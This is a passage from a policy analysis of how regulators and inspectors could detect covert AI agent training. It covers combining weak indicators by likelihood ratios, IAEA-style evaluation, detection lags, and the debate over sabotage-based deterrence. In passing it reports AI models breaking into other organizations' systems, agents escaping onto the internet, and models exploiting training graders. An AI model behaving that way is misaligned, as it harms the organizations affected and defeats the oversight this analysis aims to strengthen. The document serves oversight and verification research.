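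A false statement may be the most useful trace, because investigators can compare it with records the firm doesn't control. If the coding firm says it bought 10,000 tasks only for testing, investigators can check that claim against the vendor's correspondence and the hours the firm's chips ran. A forged test report would be much stronger evidence than restricted access, since honest firms rarely forge one. It still might not reveal what the firm was hiding. In Iraq's case, analysts mistook concealment for proof of weapons.

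This approach depends on a regulator requiring firms to declare agentic training. Without that requirement, the coding firm can stay silent about its training and doesn't have to lie.

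## Combining weak indicators into a judgment

An honest firm could post odd job ads, buy thousands of training tasks and leave some chip-hours unexplained. An investigator has to decide how suspicious these signs are together. Combining the signs takes only simple arithmetic, but the result will be badly wrong if the investigator counts the same fact twice or forgets how rare covert programs are.

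### Updating from a 2% starting point

Suppose one in 50 firms like the coding firm runs a covert program. This base rate of 2% equals odds of 1 to 49, and each indicator multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The investigator finds three indicators. The firm has advertised for engineers with experience with very long tasks, a vendor's invoice shows a large order of office tasks, and a newsletter reports that the firm is training an agent. The ratios below are invented.

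| Evidence so far | Ratio of the latest item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Job ads | 3 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Ads and invoice | 4 | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| Ads, invoice and newsletter with its own source | 5 | 60 to 49 | 55% |
| Ads, invoice and newsletter based on the same invoice | 1 | 12 to 49 | 20% |

If the newsletter's writer spoke to an engineer at the firm, the report raises the probability from 20% to 55%. If the writer saw only the vendor's invoice, the investigator has learned nothing new and the probability stays at 20%. The prewar briefings on Iraq included many articles based on one source, which encouraged readers to treat them as independent evidence.

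*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on convincing but false AI-generated results in science, states that ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Observations of honest firms can easily fail this condition. Suppose 40% of covert programs and 10% of honest firms place a large task order, for a ratio of 4. An honest firm that is expanding its licensed assistant may both advertise jobs and buy tasks, so perhaps 25% of honest firms with such ads place the order. The order then has a ratio of only 1.6, and the three indicators together give a probability of 33%.

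*Phantom Evidence* also argues that the size of a ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is false. If every covert program rents chips in bulk, the ratio is 2 when half of honest firms do too, and 20 when only one in 20 does. An investigator could therefore learn a lot by studying firms that nobody suspects, but there seems to be no published data on how often honest AI developers show such signs.

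The starting probability is just as uncertain, because no one has detected a covert agent program. If one firm in 1,000 had such a program, a firm showing the same three independent indicators would have about a 6% chance of having one. If one in ten did, the chance would be 87%, so two investigators who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about whether to act.

Searches that find nothing are also evidence. Suppose the investigator ran ten checks, of which three produced the indicators above and seven found nothing. If covert programs hide their traces well, a check that finds nothing might have a likelihood ratio of 0.89, as in the earlier example of concealed task orders. Seven such results reduce the probability from 55% to 35%, provided the checks are independent. An investigator who reports only the three positive results will therefore overstate the probability that the firm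 is guilty.

### Screening a thousand organizations

A regulator may start without a suspect. Suppose it runs an automatic check on 1,000 organizations, one of which has a covert program. The check flags covert programs 90% of the time and honest organizations 5% of the time.

expected correct flags = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

expected false flags = 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

chance that a flag is correct = 0.9 ÷ 50.9 ≈ 1.8%

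The check is quite good, since a flag multiplies the odds by 18, but the odds started at 1 to 999. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detector catches 95 of 100 AI-generated essays. Only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated, because human essays are far more common and it wrongly flags hundreds of them. The paper also warns that a score of "98% AI-generated" is not necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the essay. A regulator should be equally careful with software that gives each firm a risk score.

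Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *Signals in the Noise* quotes an AI security engineer on years of attempts to flag unusual server or browser behavior automatically: "we never really succeeded at that."

Repeated checks help a great deal if they are independent. If the regulator runs a second check with the same error rates on the 51 or so flagged organizations, a flag from both checks is correct about 24% of the time. With a third such check, a flag from all three is correct about 85% of the time, but the regulator would miss the real program 27% of the time, because all three checks must flag it. If the checks all use the same purchase records, the second and third may add almost nothing.

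### Responding to a flag

A flag that is correct 1.8% of the time points to an innocent organization about 55 times for every covert program it finds. Acting on it is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a covert program is at least 55 times the harm the action does to an innocent organization. A letter asking for an explanation easily meets this condition, but a large fine almost certainly doesn't. Fining so many innocent firms would also give other firms a reason to stop cooperating.

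Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity. Applied to the coding firm, they might work as follows.

1. Clarification. The regulator asks what the 10,000 tasks were for. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions.
2. Focused investigation. Inspectors use their normal methods more intensively, for instance by interviewing more of the firm's staff or re-running more of its declared jobs. The expense gives the firm a reason to keep good records.
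3. More intrusive checks. The firm lets automated tests reveal more than a yes or no, or lets inspectors read its code directly.
4. A precautionary pause. In an extreme case, the firm switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation, which could be very expensive.
5. A partial penalty. The regulator imposes part of a penalty, or imposes it with some probability, so that the firm can't get away with a serious violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

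Someone who thinks a secretly developed AI agent could cause a catastrophe might accept a pause even at a fairly low probability that one is being developed. That argument doesn't justify penalties, which can wait for better evidence. Even very poor evidence can be useful in the first two steps. Scher makes this point about lie detectors.

### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

The International Atomic Energy Agency has combined many kinds of evidence for decades. After it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, it began to evaluate each state as a whole.

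*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The state supplies declarations, and sometimes voluntary reports on trade and shipping routes. The agency's inspectors measure material and check the design of plants. The third stream includes satellite images, scientific papers, news and information from other states. The agency's software collects open-source items twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking items about their assigned countries.

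Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency compare information from different sources. Suppose a state declares no uranium enrichment work, but another country reports selling it specialized steel, the state's scientists have published on fast-spinning cylinders, and a satellite image shows a new building with a heavy power supply. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they would give the agency good reason to ask questions.

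According to IAEA training slides, analysts also consider every plausible path to weapons material. They work out which steps a state would still have to take on each path and look for signs of those steps. A regulator could do the same for the coding firm. The firm could buy environments, build its own or train its model on recordings of another company's agent, and each path would leave different records. Finding no purchases in vendors' invoices would rule out only the first path.

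IAEA analysts list unresolved issues in an annual report on the state, and the agency then draws one of several conclusions. The strongest, according to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities." If the agency has found no sign of cheating but is still investigating possible undeclared work, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. A state under the standard agreement can't receive the strongest conclusion unless it also has an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

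For 2024, the IAEA reached its strongest conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 of the others, it could vouch only for declared material. An EU statement from 2026 again puts the number of strongest conclusions at 75, with 63 evaluations still open. So even an experienced agency with legal access to sites often can't say that a state has nothing hidden, despite finding no evidence of cheating. An AI regulator would need a similar category for firms where it has found no violation but can't rule one out, because people could easily mistake a lack of evidence for proof of compliance.

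In Iran, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, which they began visiting in 2019. Uranium particles can arrive on contaminated equipment, so the inspectors had to ask Iran for an explanation. In May 2025 the agency assessed that Varamin, Turquzabad and another site, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the undeclared material and activities.

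Evaluating whole states is also politically difficult. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), from a research center in Vienna, recounts how some member states objected to the approach in 2012. Years of consultations followed, and states were still debating it in 2021. Russia, one of the critics, worried about subjective judgments and reliance on other countries' intelligence. AI companies would probably make the same complaint if a regulator inspected them more often because of a secret tip.

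### Adapting the toolkit to AI

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible AI versions and rated how feasible each AI version would be. Three examples received very different ratings.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of papers, patents, leaks, company announcements and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
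| Voluntary reports by states | Developers publish summaries of computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because it depends on the companies |
| Itemized list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data center | Low, because it needs a central body with power to demand it |

The ratings measure how easy the tools would be to introduce. Krawec did not test how many covert programs the tools would detect. A developer could keep a secret program out of both the public database and voluntary reports. The hardware list would be harder to evade because inspectors could count the machines. Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements so that analysts can check each against the others.

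Another proposal would copy the systems that banks use against money laundering. Software would collect public records on company ownership, server shipments, building permits, electricity and water use, and hiring, then link records that seem to belong to the same owner. For example, one company might lease a warehouse, a second import servers, and a third apply for a large power connection. None of this is remarkable alone, but it would be worth investigating if the same person controlled all three companies.

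The proposal is still a rough idea, with no test results. Its main advantage is that it could find connections an analyst reading one database at a time would miss. But honest companies also use subsidiaries to lease land and buy equipment, so a bigger database would produce more false leads as well as more real ones. Industry estimates often put false alarms at over 90% of alerts from banks' own systems, although banks rarely publish the underlying figures.

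### Competing hypotheses, checklists and forecasts

Intelligence agencies have developed methods to keep analysts from seeing only what they expect. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists several explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The American analyst who exposed Libya's staged fire at Rabta made this kind of comparison.

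For the coding firm, the explanations might be secret agent training and honest testing of its assistant. The order of 10,000 tasks is consistent with both. The missing test reports count against honest testing, and the absence of unexplained chip-hours counts against secret training, unless the firm mislabeled its chip-hours. The simplest form of the method ignores how strongly the evidence supports each explanation, so the order gets the same mark in both columns even if it is eight times as probable under secret training as under honest testing.

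Experiments have given the method little support. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with others from the same group who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced the tendency to favor a first belief, but only among participants without professional experience in analysis. The method may still be worth using as a record, because analysts who use it must write down innocent explanations that someone else can check.

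Analysts using a checklist of indicators decide which signs matter, and how much weight each should have, before they look at a particular case. The IAEA has such a list, which describes each step toward weapons material and rates its signs as strong, medium or weak. A regulator with a list like this couldn't easily find clean accounts and then decide that they are suspicious.

Direct evidence on intelligence checklists is scarce. The closest large body of research compares fixed rules with expert judgment, mostly in medicine and psychology. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 such studies and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average, while experts did substantially better in only a few. Doctors can later find out who was ill and adjust the weight a rule gives each sign, but nobody has a set of known covert agent programs to do this with. A firm that obtains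 the checklist can also avoid the signs on it.

Forecasting has the best evidence behind it. An analyst gives a probability for an event, and later someone scores it:

error score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Probability forecasts can be scored by comparing them with the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' scores by 6% to 11% each year (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016). Combining judgments can help even more. In Mandel's experiment, average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined them across analysts.

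A regulator could easily have several analysts judge the coding firm separately before they talk to each other. Averaging their judgments removes some of their individual mistakes, but it won't help if they all trust the same false informant. Scoring the analysts is hard when nobody ever learns whether a program exists, so the regulator could ask them questions that it will be able to answer, such as whether next month's inspection will find more than a million unexplained chip-hours. If an analyst does well on these questions, the regulator has some reason to trust that analyst's judgment about whether a program exists.

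### Better analysis and the fear of spying

Combining evidence also has a drawback for the organization under inspection. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better analysis makes compliance data more useful for spying, so states will share less of it.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and inspectors receive brief reports on how each side uses its chips. A series of these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined the reports with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications could learn a lot about when the next model will be ready. States would also have to worry about what future AI systems could extract from stored data.

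Fear of this would lead a state to restrict its data, leaving the other side less sure that the state was complying. The other side would then ask for more access, which would make the fear worse. Domestic opponents could exploit the remaining doubt by demanding an impossible standard of proof. Daley's example is the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The gap reflected political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

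Daley's main remedy is "filterability," which means that inspectors should be able to learn whether a state has complied without learning much else, and the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. For the coding firm, a trusted computer might examine the training logs and report only whether they contain evidence of undeclared agentic training. Engineers would have to test how much an inspector could learn by asking repeatedly or combining the answers with other data.

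Daley also wants experts to test claims about cheating under conditions agreed in advance, and to publish how uncertain their conclusions are without explaining how to evade detection. Governments and companies should run joint trials before they take fixed positions on a treaty. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but they took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

These measures have limits, most of which Daley acknowledges. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A panel of experts is useful only if both sides trust it. Daley also assumes that both countries want early warning, but a country that expects a lasting lead might prefer secrecy.

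The argument is plausible, but it rests on history and reasoning, and nobody has measured how much sharing falls when analysis improves. It also applies less to a regulator and a domestic company, because the regulator can compel the company to hand over data. AI may not make analysis as powerful as Daley fears. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise, which would make human informants more important.

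### Who could put the evidence together

To judge the coding firm, an investigator would probably need both the secret sources of intelligence agencies and the company records that auditors see, but each side has good reason to withhold its evidence from the other. An agency that reveals an intercept may lose the source, and a company may stop cooperating if auditors pass its records to the agency.

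Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could detect by combining all their methods. Satellite monitoring does have a precedent in arms control treaties, which from the 1970s onward allowed it and forbade interference with it. Scher suggests giving auditors steadier access by stationing them full-time at major AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

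The simplest way to combine an agency's intelligence with an audit is for the agency to tell auditors where to look. The auditors then collect their own evidence, which the firm can see and respond to. Nuclear inspectors already depend on such tips. But the auditors may find nothing, either because the agency was wrong or because the firm hid the records. They can't easily tell which if they don't know the source of the tip.

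An agency could say how strong its evidence is without describing it, for instance by reporting a likelihood ratio of 5. The regulator could then multiply its own odds by 5, but this would count the same person's account twice if the agency's informant was the dismissed engineer who had already written to the regulator. To avoid this, someone has to know where both reports came from.

A joint body could combine the indicators. In Daley's imagined agreement, two countries run a secretariat that compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access when they don't match. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a US government center for AI standards lead a verification consortium with industry, and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing. Neither of IFP's recommendations alone would bring secret sources and company records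 together.

Within one country, a regulator could give a few staff members security clearances and let them see both the indicators and their sources. They could check whether any indicators share a source and pass on only their combined estimate. This would be harder in an international body, because its members would have to trust officials from rival states with the names of informants.

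## How fast each signal arrives compared with agent development

Even an investigator who combines the evidence well may finish too late. The delay between the start of a covert program and a response to it has four parts.

1. A trace comes into existence. The coding firm may plan its agent for weeks before it orders a single training task.
2. Somebody collects the trace. The vendor has the invoice at once, but an auditor may not see it until the end of the year.
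3. Somebody recognizes what the trace means. The auditor has to notice that 10,000 office tasks don't fit a license for a coding assistant.
4. Somebody becomes able to act. A regulator may need a legal basis, a hearing or the agreement of other states.

The detection lag is the sum of the first three intervals, and recognition can take up most of it. When Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, the company's logs recorded the intrusions immediately, but staff took up to eight months to notice them.

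Authorities can also be slow to act. American subpoenas came about three months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the European Commission had still not opened formal proceedings more than four months after the admission. Inspectors first visited Iran's Natanz nuclear site six months after an exile group exposed it.

### Lags for each signal

In the table, M marks a lag from a recorded case and E marks a rough estimate. Most of the recorded cases involved weapons programs or companies that weren't hiding from a regulator, so they are only a loose guide to covert AI work. The table leaves out the fourth interval, which depends more on who responds than on the signal.

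| Signal | When a trace appears | Until someone collects it | Until someone recognizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center | Before training, often by a year or more (E) | Days to months (E) | Weeks with a lead, years without one (E) |
| Heat and electricity use | During training | Up to a month for utility records (E) | Months (E) |
| Chip purchases | Before training, by about three months (E) | Weeks to months (E) | Three months or more for estimates of smuggled chips (M) |
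| Use of declared chips | During training | Up to a year with annual accounts (E) | Months (E) |
| Task purchases | Before training, by weeks or months (E) | Months (E) | In one case, at least six weeks after the trained model was available (M) |
| Job advertisements | Before training, by months (E) | One day with a daily archive (M) | Weeks to months (E) |
| Published methods | Before training, if at all | Days (E) | 11 months for DeepSeek's method (M) |
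| Missing papers and researchers | Before training | Months (E) | About two years in Flyorov's case (M) |
| Product behavior | Only after release | Days (E) | Up to about three months (M) |
| Web traces | During testing or use | Immediately, in server logs (M) | Nine days to eight months (M) |
| Suspicious payments | At any purchase | 30 to 60 days after a bank detects them (legal limit) | Months (E) |
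| Insider reports | At any stage | 15 years for Biopreparat, 28 for Dimona (M) | Days to months (E) |
| Reports from the public | Before training, if there is construction | Weeks (E) | Months (E) |

Product tests are fairly quick once the product is available. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 within three weeks of the model's release in February 2026, but took at least nine weeks with Gemini 3 Pro. METR listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result.

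A model can also exist for weeks before the public reads about it. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published a summary on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. METR could test the model that early only because Anthropic gave it access.

Outsiders have learned of task purchases late. SemiAnalysis described the purchases behind the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in January 2026, but METR had already tested the model by November 19, 2025. Requiring vendors to report large orders within a month would probably give a regulator more time than better analysis would.

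### How long a training run takes

Training may be the shortest part of a covert project. The time it takes is:

run time = operations ÷ (number of chips × full speed of one chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's full speed that a job achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s need 250,000 seconds, or about three days, to perform 10²³ operations.

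| H100s | Time for 10²³ operations at 40% utilization | At 10% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 29 days | 4 months |
| 16 | 6 months | 2 years |

These figures assume that every chip works on the same job without breaking down, and that the first run succeeds. Real projects also need experiments and repeated runs, which could make the total several times larger. The 10% column illustrates the lower efficiency of reinforcement learning, in which the model may also have to wait for simulated software to respond.

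The 10²³ figure is the limit on operations for further training that Koopmanschap and Barten found in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, whose cooling equipment would look much like a supermarket's, could reach that limit over a long weekend. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about six months to reach the limit, so if inspectors can find the larger clusters, the rule on cluster size gives them far more time than the limit on operations does.

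The draft would also shorten the wait on monitored chips. According to MIRI, developers would have to report any training above 10²² operations and hand over the code. Inspectors, probably aided by software, would check the code against a list of approved methods. An unapproved method would be a warning sign well before the run reached 10²³ operations.

Low utilization could complicate such a limit, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. At 40% utilization, the 147,000 chip-hours of R1's extra training would amount to about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the limit. Below about 19%, the same chip-hours would stay under it. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours therefore can't tell whether a run of that size exceeded the limit.

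### The chance of detection over months and years

If investigators have the same chance p of detecting a program each month, the chance that they detect it within n months is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the monthly chance of detection, is 3%. The cumulative chance of detection is then 17% after six months, 31% after a year and 67% after three years. Investigators would need 23 months to have an even chance, and p would have to be 11% for them to have one within six months. The chance of detection during a single three-day training run would be about 0.3%.

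The formula treats each month as a fresh attempt, which is probably too optimistic. Some programs are much better hidden than others, and investigators tend to find the careless ones first. Suppose they have a 6% monthly chance of finding each program in one half of the total, and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average chance in the first month is still 3%, and the six-month figure hardly changes, at 16%. But after three years they would have found only 45% of programs instead of the 67% given by the formula, and they could never find more than half.

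The monthly chance of detection also depends on what the program is doing. It would be higher while the firm hires engineers and orders tasks, then lower once a small team is training on chips the firm already owns. A regulator that starts looking after these preparations are over has missed some of the months when detection was most likely.

### How quickly agents improve

An agent can improve a great deal during a long detection lag. The best-known measure of this improvement is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent has an even chance of completing. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

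METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. A revision in early 2026 put its growth since 2024 at around tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a similar pace on a separate set of machine learning tasks. There the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. However, a language model predicted how long those tasks would take a person, whereas METR mostly timed real experts.

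The growth during a detection lag is then:

growth in horizon = 2^(detection lag ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 4.8 months, an eight-month lag gives a threefold increase. A lag of 23 months, the time needed for an even chance of detection in the earlier example, gives a 28-fold increase. A covert program with few chips might not keep up with the public trend, so these figures are closer to upper estimates.

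The same proportional increase in the horizon can be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for these systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth may be a poor guide to how quickly agents will learn to handle longer projects.

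METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This makes it harder to judge a suspicious product against the normal trend.

Outsiders may also see a slower trend than insiders do. METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI systems doing AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the released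 models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

Even this unusually open investigation gave the public only a partial view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up.

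In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

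Both findings could be right. METR compared one company's progress with its own past, while Naam compared tidy test tasks with messy real ones, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's comparison is probably the better guide to the coding firm, which wants an agent that can finish whole projects. It suggests that the firm would take longer to get a reliable agent than the benchmark trend implies, which would give investigators more time.

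### How long a new agent takes to build

Release dates give a rough idea of the pace at large companies. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added results for five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, or about one every two months. These intervals don't show how long each model took to develop, because a company can work on several at once.

DeepSeek's record has the same limitation. R1 came out a month after the paper on its underlying model but 11 months after the paper on its training method, so the final training was a small part of a much longer effort.

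The coding firm already has a model, engineers and chips. By a rough estimate, it would need three to nine months to turn its assistant into a useful agent. It would spend most of that time preparing tasks, fixing graders that the model has learned to exploit, and repeating failed runs.

Suppose a firm takes six months to develop an agent for its own use. It orders tasks in month 1, starts training in month 3 and first lets the agent onto the internet in month 5. An annual chip account would reach the regulator in month 12, six months after the agent was ready. If a website recorded the agent's visit, the lags from the 2026 escapes suggest that someone would identify the firm as the agent's developer between month 5 and month 13. Nobody would test the agent as a product, because the firm would not release it.

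A report from the vendor within 30 days would reach the regulator by month 2, before training began. An engineer could warn the regulator just as early, but even at 100 times Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance that one of 40 insiders exposes the project within six months is about 0.8%. Early warning of a project like this one therefore depends heavily on rules about reporting purchases. Outsiders would have more time if a state first had to build a large data center, since construction alone can take close to two years.

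### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that governments should stop a rival's dangerous AI project, by force if necessary. To do so, governments would need warning early enough for sabotage to work. The three are concerned with AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, a much bigger step than the coding firm's agent.

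Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the claim that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. States would try to disrupt the rival's project first, so the co-authors want them to make the threat explicit and organize it in steps. A state might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and eventually attacks on other targets. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. One trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

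Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that states can't observe one another's AI development well enough to judge their progress. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. The work is also spread across many organizations, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying on a rival to monitor its progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring could provoke a conflict.

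Arnold's objection about speed is that a breakthrough might come and go before anyone had a clear picture of it. A government that feared this would be tempted to attack on weak evidence, since waiting could mean losing everything. Its rival would know that and might strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. They also think the targets would be easy to find, because leading developers need huge, hot data centers that are hard to build underground. If a recursion still proved too fast, they say, states could agree on an earlier trigger with a wider safety margin.

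In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI calls for an earlier trigger because it considers the start of automated research about the last point at which a state could react. A rival could also approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

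According to the same essay, sabotage would probably do no more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe long before anyone builds a superintelligent system.

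MIRI is much more optimistic about detection under such an agreement. It expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, leaving too few undetected for a serious covert attempt at superintelligence. If the checks proved inadequate, MIRI expects frightened governments to spend billions of dollars improving them and to threaten to destroy any infrastructure that a state refused to open to inspectors.

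Inspectors might still not know how far an undetected program had got. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a covert program might have. MIRI's post expresses mixed feelings about this, and says it sometimes sounds like "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff."

Arnold and MIRI disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different levels of cooperation. Arnold assumes that rivals mostly spy on each other, while MIRI assumes that governments have accepted inspectors and factory monitoring. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will move states from mostly spying on each other to accepting this oversight.

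Arnold and MIRI disagree about speed. METR's finding at Anthropic is some of the best recent evidence, and it partly supports both. If progress is twice as fast, a year's warning shrinks to six months, or to between four and nine months across METR's interval. That is still more than Arnold's worst case of days or hours, but the pace of one company that still employs human researchers can't show how fast a fully automated project would move. The finding also weakens an assumption behind MIRI's optimism, that people rather than AI systems still drive AI research. MIRI acknowledges that widely available AI researchers would undermine many of its plans.

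The dispute also depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. Hendrycks and Khoja assume enormous data centers, and MIRI assumes that a modest number of leftover chips wouldn't be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the requirement over time, which would let a project fit into smaller, less conspicuous sites. An ordinary agent may already need little computing power. Even 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess at the number of unmonitored chips, could reach the draft treaty's limit on further training in about seven hours.
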